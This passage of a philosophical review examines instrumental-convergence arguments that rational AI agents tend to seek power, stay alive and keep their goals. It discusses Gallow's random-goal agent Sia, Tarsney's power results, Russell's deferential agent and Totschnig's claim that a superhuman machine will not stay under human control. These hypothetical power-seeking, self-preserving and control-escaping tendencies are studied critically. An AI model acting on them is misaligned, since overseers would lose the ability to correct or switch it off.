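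If she could plan to hand over the paperclip and stick to the plan, she would end up with 99. Her later freedom to make a fully informed choice is a liability only because she can't rely on herself. In this respect she is like the woman who watches no television on her coffee break.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed designing artificial agents that would have a reason to let others take control. Wright and Sparks explain that such an agent would pursue people's objectives but remain uncertain what these were, so it would have an incentive to ask people before acting, and even to let them switch it off. Like Greta with her accountant, the agent gives up control because somebody else is better placed to achieve what it wants. Wright and Sparks object that people sometimes want things that aren't good. Even if this is a reason not to give an agent that goal, deferring is no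 less rational for an agent that has it.

### What an agent with random goals would choose

None of these cases refutes Omohundro and Bostrom, who claimed only that keeping control helps with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. To find out how wide the range is, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and works out what she would probably choose.

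Gallow first distinguishes whether something would be useful to Sia if she had it from whether it would be rational for her to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she shouldn't stop to improve her mind or gather resources, because that would keep you waiting. Some people suggest that a superintelligence could acquire such things with few downsides. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this suggestion already assumes something about what Sia wants.

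He then treats Sia's desires as if they were drawn at random. We don't expect her to like any one outcome more than any other, she is as likely to like an outcome more than average as to like it less by the same amount, and how much she likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much she likes another. Given any two options in a single choice, she is then as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is to gather resources and the other is to dance the Macarena.

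That result is less damaging to Bostrom than it sounds. Suppose Sia has a hundred plans, of which eighty begin with saving money. If we compare any two plans, each may be equally likely to suit her better, but the plan that suits her best will probably begin with saving money. So we also need to ask which first steps the best plans tend to share. When Gallow turns to choices with several options or several stages, he finds three biases.

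Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. If an option could lead to many different outcomes, the ones she likes tend to balance the ones she dislikes, so the option is seldom very good or very bad for her. An option with one certain outcome has no such balance, so it is more likely to be the best option available, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three options, she is 38% likely to choose the one that leaves least to chance, and 33% and 29% likely to choose the other two, instead of a third each.

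She is also more likely to choose options that lead to further choices. Suppose that she is offered a different prize on each of five days and can take only one. If each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 80% chance that she will wait on the first day.

Finally, in many decisions a rational agent is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that if she changes her desires now, she will certainly choose *a*. Changing them then leads to only one outcome, having *a* with new desires. If she keeps them, she can choose either *a* or *b* with her old desires. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one she likes most, the chance that she will keep her desires is two in three. The remaining one in three is the chance that she most likes having *a* with new desires, which Gallow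 allows is possible.

The bias towards further choices comes closest to the claim that a rational agent will pursue control over its later choices. But Gallow shows that this bias can favour risking death over staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of the plans open to her begin with a round of roulette, because the safe option leads to no further choices. So, other things being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play. Playing is a strange way to pursue autonomy, which suggests that the number of choices ahead is a poor measure of an agent's control.

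Tarsney offers a better measure of power, and with it the strongest defence of the instrumental argument so far. He treats an agent's options as the different sets of probabilities it could give to the possible outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even run some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power, because a living agent can generally bring about whatever would have happened after its death simply by doing nothing.

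But most choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney also proves that there is no complete ranking by power that we could use to predict what an agent with random goals is likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two positions. With four possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the chance of a satisfactory outcome for two kinds of agent.

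| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent satisfied by every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent satisfied by only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should choose the first position, and one that is hard to please should choose the second. If we don't know which kind of agent it is, we can't say which position it is more likely to choose.

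Greta's choice about her tax return is like this. If she does the return herself, she can still file late, which the accountant wouldn't do for her, and if she delegates it, she gets a 95% chance of success, which she couldn't achieve alone. Neither option includes everything the other offers, so we can't predict what she will do from facts about power in general.

Tarsney thinks we can learn more from his results about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Most agents would find absolute power, or something close to it, attractive unless they would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it or already expected to do very well without it. We may learn rather little from the results about an agent that lives among others of similar strength and for whom pursuing power is risky.

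An agent can have even absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, without taking power from anyone else. He imagines some friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that if any of them proposed a topping, the rest would go along with it. Each of them could bring about any order, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An agent could therefore have a great deal of power and still depend on others, because its power could consist in their willingness to cooperate.

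Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks we still need a better argument that agents will pursue what is useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without wanting to wipe out all their competitors, since they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. Sharadin (2024) considers two accounts of what it is to promote a goal, and argues that accepting either undermines the more alarming conclusions of the instrumental convergence argument.

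An agent might also dislike seeking power, even when doing so would help it. Tarsney leaves this possibility largely for later work, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. That seems right, but we usually know something about an agent, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual artificial agents will be anything like random. Once we know what an agent wants and can do, we can predict its choices directly and rely less on a general tendency to seek control.

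### Keeping one's final goal

Gallow partly confirms the claim that a rational agent will keep its final goals, which looks like the safest part of the instrumental argument, but he also describes an exception. Sia's only goal is to press the button on her left as often as possible. Whenever she presses it, it makes her want only to press the button on her right, and pressing that one makes her want to press the left one again. She therefore achieves her goal best by pressing the left button whenever she wants to, although each press makes her lose that goal.

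Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more general objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. It can take suitable means while it has the goal, and once it has dropped the goal, instrumental rationality no longer requires it to take them. So there seems to be no moment at which the agent is instrumentally irrational.

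This fits the wide-scope requirement of means-end coherence, which Brunero's son could satisfy by giving up his bike ride. The objection is weaker when an agent arranges to change its goal later. Suppose Colin still wants to record every lorry that passes, and tonight he can take a pill that will make him indifferent to lorries by the morning. If he takes it, he acts against a goal he still has. So even if instrumental rationality permits an agent to change its mind about a goal, it can count against arranging to lose that goal later.

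An agent might also have a moral reason to keep a goal. Someone who believes that cruelty to animals is wrong has a reason not to become a person who would be cruel to them. Southan and colleagues allow for this, but point out that the reason comes from a moral belief. The instrumental argument was supposed to apply to any agent, whatever its goals, including one with no moral beliefs.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, connects this question with autonomy. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, as a self-driving car does. Totschnig notes that philosophers usually mean something stronger, which is the capacity to decide for oneself what one's goal or principle will be. He calls this *full autonomy*, and thinks that an artificial agent could have it. He opposes what he calls the *finality argument*:

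1. A rational agent judges every action by its final goal.
2. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. No higher goal could justify the change, because the final goal is the highest one.
4. So a rational agent will never change its final goal, and can't be fully autonomous.

If this argument is sound, an agent that tries to keep control of itself in order to achieve its goals has a reason not to be fully autonomous, because the power to choose a new final goal would also threaten the goal it has.

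People sometimes change what they live for, as when someone gives up a political cause and devotes herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that human minds are the messy product of evolution, and that most people never had a single final goal. They are also unpersuaded that refusing to reconsider one's goals is a sign of stupidity. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that turns the universe into paperclips. He accepts that the project looks mad to us, but warns against assuming that an artificial mind would share our sense of what is absurd. Totschnig finds both replies plausible up to a point.

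His main objection is that an agent's goal depends on how the agent understands the world, partly because that understanding determines what the goal means. Totschnig borrows an example from Steve Petersen, who asked whether something shaped like a paperclip still counts as one if all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, has been turned into paperclips. If the machine decides that it doesn't, it will leave most of the universe alone. More exact instructions would not remove the problem, because technical terms rely on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone had told us two centuries ago to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought was released in burning. We would now have to decide what to do about that instruction, since phlogiston doesn't exist.

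Bostrom and others accept that a machine would have to learn what a complicated goal such as serving humanity involves, but they can say that its goal stays the same as it learns. Totschnig thinks the machine's interpretation could drift so far that it would, in practice, be choosing its own goal. Whether it would be doing so depends on how far the interpretation drifts. If you ask a friend to look after your garden, and she learns over the summer that roses need pruning, she still has the same aim and understands better what you wanted.

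The other part of his objection is about whether the goal is worth having. According to Totschnig, a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only because some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid by the values it recognised. He considers four possible sources of values (the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will) and thinks that, whichever is correct, we should expect such a machine to change its original goal.

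Totschnig regards this as incontrovertible, but it relies on the same "therefore" that caused trouble in Greta's case. Colin may understand that nothing supports his interest in lorries and still go on writing down their numbers. A machine could likewise know that its goal has no justification and still pursue it. We can rule this out if we call an agent rational only when it responds to the reasons for having one end or another, as Wright and Sparks would like it to. But defenders of the finality argument use "rational" to mean good at achieving whatever one wants. Totschnig has given them a reason to doubt that every intelligent agent must keep its final goal, but he hasn't shown that an intelligent agent must revise it.

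Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a machine that makes paperclips forever, but also shouldn't hope for a superhuman machine that stays under our control. Both claims are too confident if a machine can understand that its goal is groundless without being moved by this. They also concern only full autonomy. An agent whose final goal never changed could still govern itself in Bratman's sense. Nina, for example, never decided to love her brother and may be unable to stop, but she governs herself when she looks after him.
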